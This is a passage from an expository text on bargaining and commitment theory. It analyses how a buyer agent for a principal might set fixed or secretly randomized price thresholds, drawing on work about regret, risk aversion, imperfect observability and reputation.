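No other rule has a lower worst-case regret. To see why, suppose the probability of a cost of r or less is 36.8/(100 − r) for every r from 0 to 63.2, so that 36.8% of sellers have a cost of 0. A buyer using any fixed threshold from just above 0 to 63.2 then gains 36.8 on average, and by Riley and Zeckhauser's theorem no random rule gains more. A buyer that knew each seller's cost would gain 73.6 on average. Average regret is therefore at least 36.8 under any rule, so every rule has at least that much regret at some cost.

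A hidden draw can achieve the same guarantee, but only with a different distribution, in which the thresholds run from 36.8 to 63.2. A seller with no cost asks for 36.8 and always sells, while a seller with a cost of 40 asks for about 52.6 and sells 49% of the time. This version relies on sellers working out their best ask, whereas a seller who sees the draw only has to match it.

The guarantee greatly reduces the buyer's gain in ordinary cases. The random rule beats a fixed threshold of 50 only if the seller's cost is below 13.2 or between 50 and 63.2. At a cost of 40, the random rule gains 23.2 on average, while the fixed threshold gains 50. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the random rule gains 20 on average and the fixed threshold gains 25. The guarantee also limits only the average regret over many draws. An agent that draws a threshold of 5 and meets a seller with a cost of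 6 misses a gain of 94.

Even a rough idea of the seller's cost removes most of the benefit of a random threshold. If the buyer knows that the cost lies between 20 and 30, a fixed threshold of 30 has a worst-case regret of 10, and the best random rule reduces it only to 9.3. Minimizing regret is therefore a serious argument for a random threshold only when the buyer is entering an unfamiliar market.

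*On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions* (2022) shows a similar result for several competing bidders. The selling procedure with the lowest worst-case regret is a second-price auction (the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid) with a random reserve price. More bidders mean less regret if their valuations are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, but if the valuations could be related in any way, the worst-case regret is the same as with one bidder. A buyer taking bids from several suppliers faces the same problem with the roles reversed, so it can't count on competition to limit its regret unless it knows something about how their costs are related.

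### Sellers who dislike risk

Riley and Zeckhauser noted that their theorem fails if customers are risk-averse, meaning they would give up some average gain for more certainty. A shopkeeper could accept bids with a probability that rises with the bid, and risk-averse customers would bid close to their limits to avoid losing the item.

In *Possibly-Final Offers*, Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2006) analyzed a seller facing two types of customer. The seller names a high price and, if the customer refuses, sometimes walks away and sometimes returns with a lower price. They also proved that this is equivalent to letting a single customer name a price against a secret, random reserve. A buyer's hidden threshold is the buying-side equivalent of that reserve, so the result applies directly to an agent facing one seller.

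Suppose the seller's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 60. A fixed threshold of 60 buys every time and gains 40. A fixed threshold just above 20 buys only from the low-cost seller, gaining just under 80 half the time, or about 40 on average. Now suppose the agent secretly draws its threshold, which is equally likely to be 30 or 60. The high-cost seller has to ask for 60 and sells half the time. The low-cost seller can ask for 30 and earn 10 for certain, or ask for 60 and have an even chance of earning 40.

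A risk-neutral seller would take the gamble, which is worth 20 on average. To prevent this, the agent would have to raise the lower threshold to 40, which would bring the principal's gain back to 40. But if the seller values money by its square root, a common way of modelling moderate risk aversion, an even chance of 40 is worth the same as a certain 10. The cheap seller then asks for the lower threshold even if it is only a cent above 30. The principal gains 70 when the seller is cheap, and 40 half the time when it is expensive, for an average of 45.

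More risk-averse sellers concede more. If the seller values money by its tenth root, the best hidden draw has a lower threshold of about 23.1, which comes up 23% of the time. The principal gains 53.9, compared with a maximum of 60 if it knew the cost. Miller and colleagues proved that the gain approaches this maximum as risk aversion increases without limit. The threat of refusal also has to be carried out less often as risk aversion increases.

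The benefit of a hidden random threshold depends on the mix of sellers as well as on their risk aversion. If only a fifth of the sellers have a cost of 20, sellers with square-root utility are not risk-averse enough to make randomizing worthwhile, and the agent should accept any ask up to 60. The draw must also stay hidden, because a seller who sees the threshold faces no risk. If the buyer already knows the seller's cost, a fixed threshold leaves the seller almost no profit, so the buyer has little more to gain by randomizing.

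Miller and colleagues illustrate the idea with two corporate takeovers in which a buyer claimed to be finished bidding. In 2000 Marathon Oil raised its offer for Pennaco from $17 to $19 a share and called that its "absolute, final, best, top offer." Pennaco's board had wanted at least $19.50, but accepted. Vodafone also said its offer of 53.7 of its own shares for each Mannesmann share was final, but Mannesmann held out and got 58.9. Neither target could know in advance whether the offer was really final, and a hidden threshold is meant to create the same uncertainty. Two takeovers can't establish how much that uncertainty is worth, and a large firm that sells thousands of items has little reason to fear losing one sale.

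### Sellers who count on the sale

In *Never Say Never*, Balzer and Rosato (2023) studied auctions with bidders who are bothered more by losing something they had come to expect than by risk in general. The more likely such a bidder thinks she is to win, the more it hurts to lose, and the more she will pay to avoid it. They call this the attachment effect.

In their model, a bidder values the item at t and expects to win with probability q. An increase in her chances is worth t[1 + η + η(λ − 1)q] to her per unit of probability, where η is the weight she puts on feelings of gain and loss, and a loss hurts λ times as much as an equal gain pleases. When η is 1 and λ is 2, this value is 2t for a bidder who expects to lose and almost 3t for one who is nearly sure of winning.

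When the reserve price is public, low bidders know they have no chance, so they never become attached to the idea of winning. Balzer and Rosato showed that a seller earns more by announcing a distribution and drawing a secret reserve from it. Nearly all the draws should fall close to the top of the range, to keep up the pressure to bid high. A tiny probability of a low reserve is enough to give every bidder some hope, and the fear of disappointment then makes those just below the top bid more.

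Their auctions have at least two bidders, but they cite earlier work in which a monopolist facing one loss-averse customer also gains by committing to random prices, so competition between bidders is not essential. The argument is harder to apply with the roles reversed, because their bidders become attached to an item and feel no such loss over money, whereas a seller stands to receive money and may be attached to the item it already has. It would apply to a buyer agent only if the seller had started counting on the proceeds, like someone selling a car to pay for a holiday. The argument is a much weaker reason to randomize against a pricing algorithm.

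### Costs that sellers share

An auctioneer may also keep a reserve price secret to attract more bidders. *Bidding off the Wall* (Vincent, 1995) gives an example from a common-value auction, in which the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder can only estimate that value, as with the right to drill for oil. The seller earns more by keeping her reserve secret because more bidders take part and the price then reflects the item's value more closely.

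The argument has an equivalent in procurement when suppliers share an unknown cost, such as the difficulty of digging through the same ground. But it doesn't carry over to a buyer agent facing a single seller, since there are no other bidders to attract. Nor does it strictly support randomizing the threshold. The reserve in Vincent's example is random because the seller's valuation is random, and she knows that valuation when she sets the reserve. A principal whose value is always 100 has no private information of this kind to hide.

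### Offers the agent cannot check

So far the agent has known exactly what it was buying. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) analyses what happens when the responder may be unable to judge an offer. A proposer privately sees a set of options and offers one. With some probability the responder can evaluate it, and otherwise she knows only that he chose it. A buyer agent is already in the responder's role, so the model applies without reversing the roles.

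For a responder who can't evaluate the offer, neither always accepting nor always refusing is stable in many cases. If she always accepted, the proposer would too often pick whatever suited him best. If she always refused, only offers that passed inspection could succeed, so he would propose something good for both whenever he could, and she would then do better to accept. In equilibrium, she accepts some of the time. In one example with eight options and a one-in-four chance of inspection, the proposer offers something good for both about 84% of the time. The responder accepts only about 17% of the offers she can't evaluate, and two-thirds of all proposals fail.

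The responder hasn't committed to this randomness, and she gains nothing from it on the offers she can't evaluate. Ali and colleagues also considered a responder who can commit. She may still want to accept unevaluated offers only some of the time, but she chooses the probability so that cherry-picking isn't profitable.

Suppose a seller can supply a buyer agent with either a sound item, which costs 40 and is worth 100 to the principal, or a defective one, which costs 10 and is worth nothing. The agent has a one-in-four chance of telling them apart. If it pays 55 and accepts everything it can't check, the seller supplies defective items and the principal loses 41.3 on average. If it accepts only one unchecked offer in six at the same price, the seller earns 5.6 on average from either kind. A slightly lower acceptance rate makes sound items more profitable for the seller, and the principal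 gains about 16.9.

No fixed threshold can do this while accepting all unchecked offers. Lowering the price doesn't help, because it reduces the profit on sound items by a larger proportion. But an agent can refuse every offer it can't check and set its threshold just above 40. It then buys only a quarter of the time, at a much lower price, and the principal gains almost 15. In this example, the lottery adds about 2 to what a low fixed threshold and a strict inspection rule achieve together.

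Here the agent randomizes over whether to trust an offer, and its price limit stays fixed at 55. An agent could also choose randomly among offers. Ali and colleagues examined what happens if the proposer must present two options and a responder who can't evaluate either picks one at random. When the responder can never inspect anything, she is willing to accept if the proposer's set has up to six options, compared with three under a single proposal. But with a one-in-four chance of inspection and eight or more options, requiring two proposals lowers the overall acceptance rate from about a third to a quarter.

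Better inspection helps the buyer more than either device does. In the example with defective items, raising the chance of a successful check from one in four to one in two doubles the principal's best gain, from 16.9 to 33.8. Ali and colleagues found that better inspection also helps the proposer, up to a point, because more of his good offers succeed.

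## Theory when sellers may not see the rule

The case for a low fixed threshold has so far depended on sellers knowing about it. Suppose the item is again worth 100 to the principal and costs the seller 20, and the seller asks 60 because it thinks buyers will usually pay that. If the principal secretly lowers the agent's threshold from 60 to 25, the seller still asks 60, the agent refuses, and the principal gains nothing instead of 40.

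A secret threshold only decides whether the sale goes through, so the principal does best with one that accepts every ask below 100. The principal is then no better off than a buyer that can't commit at all. A secret lottery over thresholds doesn't help either, because every draw below the ask loses the sale.

### When only some sellers look

Suppose a share s of sellers see the rule before naming a price. The rest ask 60, which is the best ask for a seller who thinks thresholds are spread evenly from 20 to 100. (The figures for thresholds and asks in this section are simple arithmetic, not published results.)

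With a fixed threshold just above 20, the principal gains almost 80 from each seller who sees it and nothing from the others. The average gain is about 80*s*, where *s* is the share of sellers who see the threshold. With a threshold of 60, the agent buys from every seller at 60 and the principal gains 40 each time. The low threshold is better if more than half of the sellers see it. With a threshold between the two, the agent pays informed sellers more than with the low one and still refuses the rest. Raising the threshold above 60 only makes the agent pay informed sellers more.

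The break-even share is lower when uninformed sellers ask high prices, because the buyer gives up less by refusing them. If they ask 80, the principal gains only 20 by accepting, so a low threshold is better once a quarter of sellers see it. If they ask 40, three-quarters have to see it.

When only some sellers know the rule, a random threshold can lose deals with those who don't. Suppose the agent draws a threshold of 40 or 60 with equal probability, and informed sellers know the odds but not the draw. They earn 20 on average whether they ask 40 or 60, and we assume they ask 40. The principal then gains 60 from each informed seller but only 20 on average from each of the others, because half of their asks fail.

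| Share of sellers who see the rule | Fixed just above 20 | Half 40, half 60 | Fixed at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 25% | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 100% | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The random threshold's gain is always halfway between the gains from the two fixed ones. No random rule can do better than a weighted average of this kind. Let a be the probability that the agent accepts an ask of 60. An informed seller can always ask 60, so it earns at least 40a and leaves the principal at most 80 − 40a. An uninformed seller gives the principal 40a on average. The principal's average gain is therefore at most

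s(80 − 40a) + (1 − s)40a = (1 − a)80s + 40a.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of 80s and 40, so it can't exceed the larger of them.

A buyer that has no idea what share of sellers see its rule might still choose the random threshold to limit its regret. Either fixed threshold can be 40 worse than the other, while the random one is never more than 20 worse than the better of the two. But if the buyer can tell whether the share is above or below a half, it should choose the fixed threshold that suits that share.

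### Sellers who work out what they can't see

Uninformed sellers may be able to guess the rule. In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) analysed a follower who sees the leader's move with a known probability and otherwise has to work out what the leader probably did. In their example, two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns 6 if both produce the ordinary amount. If the leader expands and the follower cuts back, the leader earns 7 and the follower 2. If the follower cuts back anyway, the leader can earn 10 by not expanding. If the leader expands and the follower doesn't cut back, the leader earns only 4.

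If the follower sees the leader's move less than two-thirds of the time, the leader doesn't expand and earns 6. If the follower sees it more than three-quarters of the time, the leader expands and earns 7. It earns 7 even when the follower doesn't see the move, because the follower can infer that the leader is watched too often to profit from secretly cutting its output. Between these two cutoffs, the leader randomizes, and its average payoff rises from 6 to 7.

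A buyer agent can benefit from the same reasoning. Suppose uninformed sellers expect a threshold of 25 and ask for 25. Raising the threshold to 60 would gain the principal nothing from them and cost it 35 on each informed seller, so even a small share of informed sellers can keep the threshold low. If uninformed sellers expect 60, however, a single buyer with a threshold of 25 does worse than one with a threshold of 60 unless at least about 53% of sellers see the rule. When few sellers see it, either expectation can persist, and a buyer new to the market has to take the existing one as given.

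### A slightly blurred view

Sellers may also see the rule but sometimes misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a tiny chance of error removes the whole advantage of moving first. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, explained his argument with a game that has the same payoffs as the small one from Conitzer. The leader wants to commit to Down so that the follower will play Right. Suppose the follower sees the leader's move correctly 99% of the time and sees the wrong move 1% of the time. He can trust what he sees, playing Right after Down and Left after Up, or he can ignore it and always play the same column. Each cell gives the leader's average payoff and then the follower's.

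| | Always Right | Trust what he sees | Always Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 2, 1 | 1.98, 0.99 | 0, 0 |
| Up | 3, 0 | 1.02, 0.99 | 1, 1 |

If the follower is sure the leader will play Down, he does best to always play Right, because if he sees Up, it must be an error. But if he always plays Right, the leader does better with Up, which pays her 3. He can anticipate this, so he always plays Left. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for the leader to play Up and the follower to always play Left. Each gets 1, as they would if he saw nothing. The argument works for any error rate above zero.

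Bagwell's argument applies to a published threshold. If sellers are certain that the threshold is 25, they will treat a reading of 60 as an error and still ask for 25. The buyer can then raise its threshold without sellers noticing, but unlike Bagwell's leader, it gains nothing as long as every seller asks for 25. If a few sellers ask for 60 anyway, the higher threshold becomes strictly better for the buyer. Sellers who realise this will expect 60 and ask for it, so the published figure will no longer have any effect.

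Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on ruling out randomization. In the example above, there is another equilibrium in which the leader plays Down 99% of the time and Up 1% of the time. When the follower sees Up, the observation is then as likely to be right as wrong, so he is willing to treat it as real about half the time, which is just enough to deter the leader from playing Up more often. She earns 1.99 on average, compared with 2 if he saw her move perfectly. On this view, an occasional misprint in a published threshold should cost the buyer very little.

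There are reasons to be cautious about this reply. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that at least one outcome of the perfectly observed game survives small errors, but only if the payoffs contain no special coincidences, such as different outcomes giving a player the same payoff. The pricing game has many of these because every rejected ask gives both sides zero, so the result doesn't automatically apply to it.

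Players may also fail to reach the favourable equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag worked out analytically, without simulations, where various processes of learning and imitation would lead in Bagwell's game. The published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, reports that almost all of these processes can end in an equilibrium where the leader has no advantage, and many can end only there. In that equilibrium, either player would lose by changing behaviour alone. The favourable equilibrium requires both players to randomize with exactly the right odds, although neither has any reason to prefer those odds to others. People seem to do better than this suggests. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) found that experienced players mostly kept the first mover's advantage.

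### Why real doubt helps

In Bagwell's model, the follower knows everything about the leader except her move, which he can work out, so looking tells him nothing new. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) gives the leader private information, so different kinds of leader choose different moves and the follower has a reason to pay attention to what he sees. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Maggi found that when observation errors are rare, the leader keeps nearly all of her advantage without randomizing, except perhaps where a range of leaders all make the same move.

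Suppose thresholds are either 25 or 60, and sellers read them correctly 99% of the time. An ask of 25 earns the seller 5 for certain, while an ask of 60 earns 40 if the threshold is 60 and nothing otherwise, so a seller will ask for 25 only if it is at least seven-eighths sure that the threshold is 25. Now suppose a tenth of buyers have tight budgets and can't go above 25, another tenth need the item urgently and always accept 60, and the rest can choose either threshold.

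Sellers trust the threshold they read, whatever the buyers with a choice do. If all these buyers picked 60, a seller that read 25 would still be about 92% sure the reading was right, and would ask for 25. If they all picked 25, a seller that read 60 would be just as sure, and would ask for 60. A buyer with a choice gains 74.3 on average from a threshold of 25 and 40.4 from 60, so it picks 25 and publishing the number works.

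This requires very little variety among buyers. With a 1% error rate, it is enough for about 7% of buyers to be stuck at 25 and one in 700 at 60. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that some doubt of this kind is nearly always present, because people are never completely sure of each other's preferences, beliefs or rationality. This is a judgement about how people behave, and they acknowledge that they prove nothing new about the value of commitment itself. But it seems reasonable for a market with many different buyers. A seller dealing with thousands of identical copies of one buyer agent might have much less doubt, and so less reason to check.

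### When looking costs something

Sellers may also choose not to look at the rule because looking takes time or money. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) studied contests such as two lobbying groups competing for a favourable law, where the second group can pay to see how much effort the first has made. They found that any cost of looking, however small, removes the advantage of moving first. If the second group can predict the first group's effort, it has no reason to pay to see it, so the first group acts as if its effort were invisible. The first group could give its rival a reason to look by randomizing, but it doesn't, because in these contests it always has a single most profitable level of effort.

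*The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), by the same two economists, extended the result to standard models of firms competing on quantity or price. It also found that commitment regains its value if players are only boundedly rational, meaning that they don't always choose their best option. Their earlier paper describes another exception. In a long-jump competition, the length of the first jump depends partly on luck, so the second jumper can't predict it even if he knows exactly how hard the first jumper tried. He will therefore pay a small cost to see it, and she keeps her advantage.

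The value to a seller of looking up a buyer's threshold also depends on how much profit the threshold allows. Suppose the seller's cost is 20, and half of buyers have a threshold of 25 and half have 60. A seller that doesn't look does best to ask everyone for 60. Looking lets it also sell to the buyers at 25, with a profit of 5 on each, so looking is worth 2.50 per buyer. If the low threshold were 20.10 instead, looking would be worth only 0.05 per buyer. A threshold barely above the seller's cost is the most profitable for the buyer if everyone knows it, but it gives sellers almost no reason to look it up.

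Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that commitment keeps its value if the follower wants to look at the commitment or can't avoid seeing it. A buyer agent can make its threshold hard to miss by stating it in the message that asks for a price. Sellers would have to look for a policy posted on a web page, and reading the agent's code would take even more effort.

### Learning the threshold from answers

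A seller that isn't told the rule can still learn a fixed threshold by trying different prices. If the threshold is somewhere between 0 and 100, the seller first asks 50. A refusal means the threshold is below 50, so the seller tries 25 next. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers reduce it to 100/128, or about 0.8. With a threshold of 25, the seller would get one acceptance and six refusals, and would know the threshold was between 25 and 25.8.

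Whether this helps the buyer depends on how its threshold compares with what sellers would otherwise ask. Suppose the same seller makes the agent 100 offers and would ask 60 every time if it learned nothing. The table gives the principal's total gain over the 100 offers, assuming the seller uses the first seven to search.

| Fixed threshold | Seller never learns | Seller learns from seven answers |
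|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 7,050 |
| 60 | 4,000 | About 3,900 |
| 90 | 4,000 | About 1,050 |

A buyer with a threshold of 25 loses six sales while the seller is learning, and then buys at 25 every time. A buyer with a threshold of 90 was getting the item for 60, and ends up paying almost 90. Buyers with high thresholds therefore have good reason to make them hard to infer, while buyers with low thresholds should want sellers to learn them quickly. If each seller makes only one ask and doesn't share what it learns, no seller gets the seven answers it needs to learn the threshold, and a buyer with a low threshold just loses sales. A low fixed threshold is much better suited to regular suppliers, or to a marketplace where sellers can see a buyer's history.

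A random threshold takes far longer to learn, because the same ask may be accepted one day and rejected the next. If the agent accepts a certain price about half the time, a seller needs roughly 100 asks at that price to estimate the probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. With thresholds spread evenly from 20 to 100, for example, an ask of 60 earns the seller 20 on average and an ask of 50 earns 18.75. The seller would need about 1,500 asks at each price to tell reliably which earns more.

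But this doesn't help the buyer much. The rule is hard to learn partly because the seller loses so little by getting it slightly wrong. The principal still loses half its sales when the seller asks 60.

### Lotteries seen through past draws

A seller might also learn about a random threshold from past draws. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) analysed a leader who commits to a lottery that the follower knows only from a limited number of her past moves. The follower treats the frequencies he has seen as the true odds. In most games where the players' interests aren't directly opposed, a lottery that would be best if the follower knew the exact odds does worse when he has to estimate them. The loss doesn't disappear as he sees more moves.

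The earlier random threshold of 40 or 60 has this problem. At even odds, the seller earns the same from either ask, so it has no strong reason to choose 40. If it has seen 101 past draws and asks for whichever number came up more often, it will ask for 60 half the time. The principal gains 60 when the seller asks for 40, but only 20 on average when the seller asks for 60, so the principal's overall average is 40 instead of 60. Showing the seller 1,000,001 draws wouldn't help, because 60 would still be in the majority half the time.

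Muthukumar and Sahai recommend moving the odds slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent. If the agent draws 60 only 40% of the time, an ask of 60 earns the seller 16 on average, compared with 20 for an ask of 40. A seller who has seen 101 draws will misjudge which draw is more common only about 2% of the time, and the principal gains about 59. They also tested this in simulated security games, where a defender guards one of five targets and an attacker watches before choosing one. The adjusted lotteries did much better on average than the unadjusted ones, even when the attacker had seen many past moves.

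The same paper also shows that a leader can profit from being misread if the players' interests are completely opposed, because the follower's correct response is already the worst one for her. In one such game, the leader's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the follower has seen only one of her moves, but this gain shrinks rapidly as he sees more. In other games, any benefit from being misread is limited and fades as observations accumulate. Haggling over a price is one of these other games, since a failed sale hurts both sides, so a buyer with a long visible history has little to gain from being hard to read.

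A fixed threshold avoids the estimation problem. Muthukumar and Sahai note that if the leader's best commitment is a definite action, the follower responds as intended however few moves he has seen. Their follower sees the leader's actual moves, so he would need to see a fixed threshold only once, whereas a seller who hears only yes or no needs about seven answers to find it.

### Hidden choices with known limits

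Even if sellers can't see a buyer's choice, they may know what limits it. Krähmer studied this in a model where the buyer can't commit to refusing a good price, but secretly invests to make a high valuation more likely. Suppose her valuation will be either 40 or 100, and the seller has no costs. Making the high valuation occur with probability f costs her 20f + κf²/2. The larger κ is, the faster the cost of further investment rises. The seller charges 40 if it thinks f is below 0.4, and 100 if it thinks f is above 0.4. (The numbers are illustrative, but the cost formula is Krähmer's.)

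If κ is zero and the seller charges 40, each high valuation gains the buyer 60 and costs her only 20, so she invests as much as she can. The seller would then prefer to charge 100, but at that price the buyer wouldn't invest at all. In equilibrium, the buyer chooses f = 0.4 and the seller charges 100 two-thirds of the time, so the buyer's average gain is zero. If the seller could see her choice, the buyer could choose f = 0.4, be sure of paying 40, and gain 16.

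| κ | Buyer's gain if the seller sees her choice | Buyer's gain if it doesn't | Chance of a price of 100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 50 | 12 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Higher costs reduce the buyer's gain if the seller can see her choice, but increase it if the seller can't. When κ is 100, she would not go above 0.4 even if she were certain to pay 40. The seller knows this, so it charges 40 even without seeing her choice.

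A principal that can't show sellers its threshold may get similar help from facts the sellers already know. If they know that the principal has only 30 to spend, or can buy the same item elsewhere for 30, they have no reason to ask for 60, whatever they believe about its agent.

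## Theory when the buyer may break its promise

A buyer that has promised to refuse anything above 25 will regret the promise as soon as a seller asks for 60, since the item is still worth 100 to the principal. Like Schelling's house bet, the promise works only if breaking it is impossible or costs the buyer more than it gains. (The seller's cost is again 20 unless stated otherwise, and the figures for this buyer are simple arithmetic, not published results.)

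### Temptation and detection

If sellers believe the buyer's rule, the agent has a reason to break it more often with a random threshold than with a fixed one, because sellers ask for more. Sellers who believe in a fixed threshold of 25 ask for 25, so the agent rarely has to refuse anyone. Sellers who believe in a hidden threshold drawn evenly from 20 to 100 ask for 60, and the agent has to turn down a gain of 40 in half of its dealings. The random rule does better when the two are compared at the same ask. Every ask between 25 and 100 gives the buyer a reason to break the fixed rule, but it has a reason to break the random rule only when the draw falls below the ask, which at an ask of 60 happens half the time.

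Cheating on the random rule is also harder to detect. If an agent with an announced threshold of 25 pays 60, anyone who learns the price knows that it broke its promise. An agent that pays 60 under the random rule may have drawn a threshold of 70 and kept its promise. Schelling noted that a bargainer can stake his reputation on a position only if other people learn both the position and the outcome. With a hidden lottery, they would also have to learn the draw.

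Even a fixed threshold leaves some room for evasion. Schelling's example is a union that commits itself to a wage and then accepts fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage. A seller could likewise ask 25 for the item and 35 for delivery, so the threshold should apply to the total cost. Schelling also thought commitments are more convincing when they rest on a round number or a principle. A limit of 10% below last year's price may therefore be easier to believe than an arbitrary figure.

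### When later sellers are watching

A buyer that expects to make more purchases has something to lose by breaking its rule. Suppose the agent buys one item per period, each time from a new seller who knows all the earlier asks and answers. Sellers ask for the threshold r as long as the agent has never paid more. If it ever pays more, every later seller asks for 100.

Let δ be the buyer's discount factor, which is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. It can also stand for the probability that there will be another purchase. Now a seller asks for p, which is more than r. Accepting gains the buyer 100 − p today and nothing afterwards. Refusing gains nothing today and 100 − r in every later period, which is worth δ(100 − r)/(1 − δ) today. The most tempting ask is barely above r, where accepting gains almost 100 − r. The buyer will refuse even that ask if

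δ(100 − r)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 − r.

The term 100 − r cancels, leaving δ ≥ 1/2. The condition is the same for thresholds of 25 and 60, because a lower threshold raises the temptation and the value of future purchases by the same proportion.

The buyer needs to be more patient to keep its promise if sellers may not hear about a breach or eventually forgive it. If later sellers hear about a breach with probability d, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + d), which is 2/3 when d is a half and about 0.91 when d is a tenth. If sellers always hear but forgive the buyer after charging it 100 twice, δ has to be at least 0.62. If they forgive it after charging 100 once, no buyer that discounts the future at all will keep its promise.

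The height of the threshold does matter if the buyer doesn't know sellers' costs. Sellers with costs above the threshold can't profitably sell at it, so they ask for more, and the buyer is tempted to accept even when everyone believes the rule. If only a share G of sellers have costs below the threshold, keeping the promise protects a gain in only that share of later periods, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + G). With costs spread evenly from 0 to 100, the discount factor must be at least 2/3 for a threshold of 50, 0.8 for 25, and about 0.95 for 5.

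Meeting these conditions makes a low price possible but doesn't guarantee it. Manea's lecture slides *Reputation* give a general result for a patient player who meets a series of one-time opponents. When everyone knows the game and the players' aims, any payoff for the patient player above a certain minimum can persist. Sellers may therefore charge 100 from the start, and no single seller would gain by charging less.

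### Why a private lottery is hard to police

Sellers can monitor a random rule in the same way if they learn the draws. Suppose the agent shows each seller a threshold drawn evenly from 20 to 100. The principal gains 40 on average, but when the draw is near 20, the buyer could gain almost 80 by breaking the rule, so it needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 to keep to it. If the agent hides each draw until after the sale and then publishes it, the average gain is only 20, and the buyer needs a discount factor of 0.8 to keep to the rule at every ask.

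If the agent never reveals its draws, accepting an ask of 60 doesn't prove that it cheated. Sellers who punish every such acceptance will also punish an honest agent. If they punish none, the agent will accept 60 every time.

No cleverer punishment solves this problem, because a buyer will follow the lottery honestly only if accepting and refusing are equally good for it. Otherwise it would always choose the better one. Its total gain must therefore equal what it would get by refusing today, which is nothing now plus whatever comes later. The same is true in each later period in which it uses an honest lottery. If it does so for *n* periods in a row, its total gain is at most δⁿ × 80/(1 − δ), because no buyer can gain more than 80 per period. A lottery used forever therefore gives the buyer nothing, whereas a fixed threshold just above 20 gives it close to 80/(1 − δ) if δ is at least 1/2.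 The argument applies to any lottery that sometimes refuses the price sellers actually ask.

Checking acceptance rates over many offers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an honest agent would accept an ask of 60 half the time, and sellers punish any agent that accepts at least 60 out of 100 such asks. An agent that secretly accepts each one with 60% probability escapes punishment almost half the time. An honest agent reaches the limit in about 3% of these batches, so over 25 batches it has a roughly even chance of being wrongly punished at least once.

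### Earning a reputation

So far, sellers have known that the buyer is free to break its rule. Reputation theory covers the case where they think it might not be. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) considered a player who faces a long series of opponents. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the player always uses the non-random strategy it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that a sufficiently patient player then does almost as well in every equilibrium as if it were committed.

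Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, proves this by counting how often the opponents can be surprised. In the pricing game, suppose sellers think there is a 1% chance that the buyer is bound to a threshold of 25, and the buyer always acts as if it were. A seller can earn 5 for certain by asking for 25. It will ask for 100, which would earn it 80, only if it thinks the buyer has at least a 1 in 16 chance of accepting. When the buyer refuses, the probability that it is bound rises by a factor of at least 16/15. Starting from 1%, that probability can rise this much at most 71 times without exceeding 100%, so the buyer has to refuse at most 71 sellers.

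A higher threshold takes much less time to establish because a seller risks more by testing it. If the buyer may be bound to 60, a seller that asks for more gives up a sure profit of 40, so it will do so only if it expects the buyer to accept at least half the time. Each refusal then at least doubles the probability that the buyer is bound. If sellers initially put that probability at 1%, the buyer has to refuse at most six of them. Ignoring discounting, it takes about 145 purchases before acting as if bound to 25 guarantees the buyer a larger total gain than acting as if bound to 60.

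Levine and Fudenberg warned that their result needs changing when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same. For example, a buyer that accepts 25 gives no evidence about what it would do at 60. The problem is limited here because any seller who asks for 60 gets an answer that later sellers can see.

Reputation also helps if everyone knows when the last purchase will be. A buyer known to be free to break its promise would accept any ask below 100 in the last period, so it would have no reputation to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier purchase. Wolitzky describes the standard example, in which an established firm faces a fixed number of possible competitors. Even a tiny chance that the firm always fights keeps competitors out until the last few periods, and their number doesn't grow with the length of the game.

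A buyer can in principle also earn a reputation for randomizing. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the guarantee to strategies that opponents can't see directly, provided that they can infer the strategy statistically from the outcomes. Sellers must think that the buyer may be a machine that really follows the lottery. They must also see enough answers to learn its odds, and they learn little about the odds at 40 from answers to asks at 60.

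Pei (2022), in *Reputation for playing mixed actions*, found that random strategies lose some of this protection if the patient player has private information that affects the opponents' payoffs. In one of his examples, a firm that always makes a high effort is sure of an average payoff of about 1. If its reputation is for occasionally making a slightly lower effort, its payoff may be 0.75 or less, however rarely it makes the lower effort. A buyer agent could face this problem if it had private information that affected sellers' profits, such as how often its principal returns goods.

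Reputations can also fade when sellers get unreliable reports. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for cases where any report is possible whatever the player does. Opponents who are nearly sure of a player's strategy blame an odd report on error, so the player can lapse occasionally with little harm to its reputation. The lapses continue, and opponents eventually learn that the player isn't bound to the strategy. A small, continuing chance that the player has changed can restore the value of reputation, because opponents never become too sure of the player's strategy. Regular updates to a buyer agent's software might have a similar effect.

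### When the seller is stubborn too

These guarantees are for a buyer who meets each seller only once. A seller who stays in the negotiation can build its own reputation for refusing to move. Economists usually analyse this with a model by Abreu and Gul, in which each side may be a stubborn type that names one price and never changes it. Fanning (2021), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, explains that each side gives in at a rate proportional to the generosity of its own offer. The side with the higher rate gains a reputation for stubbornness faster while it holds out.

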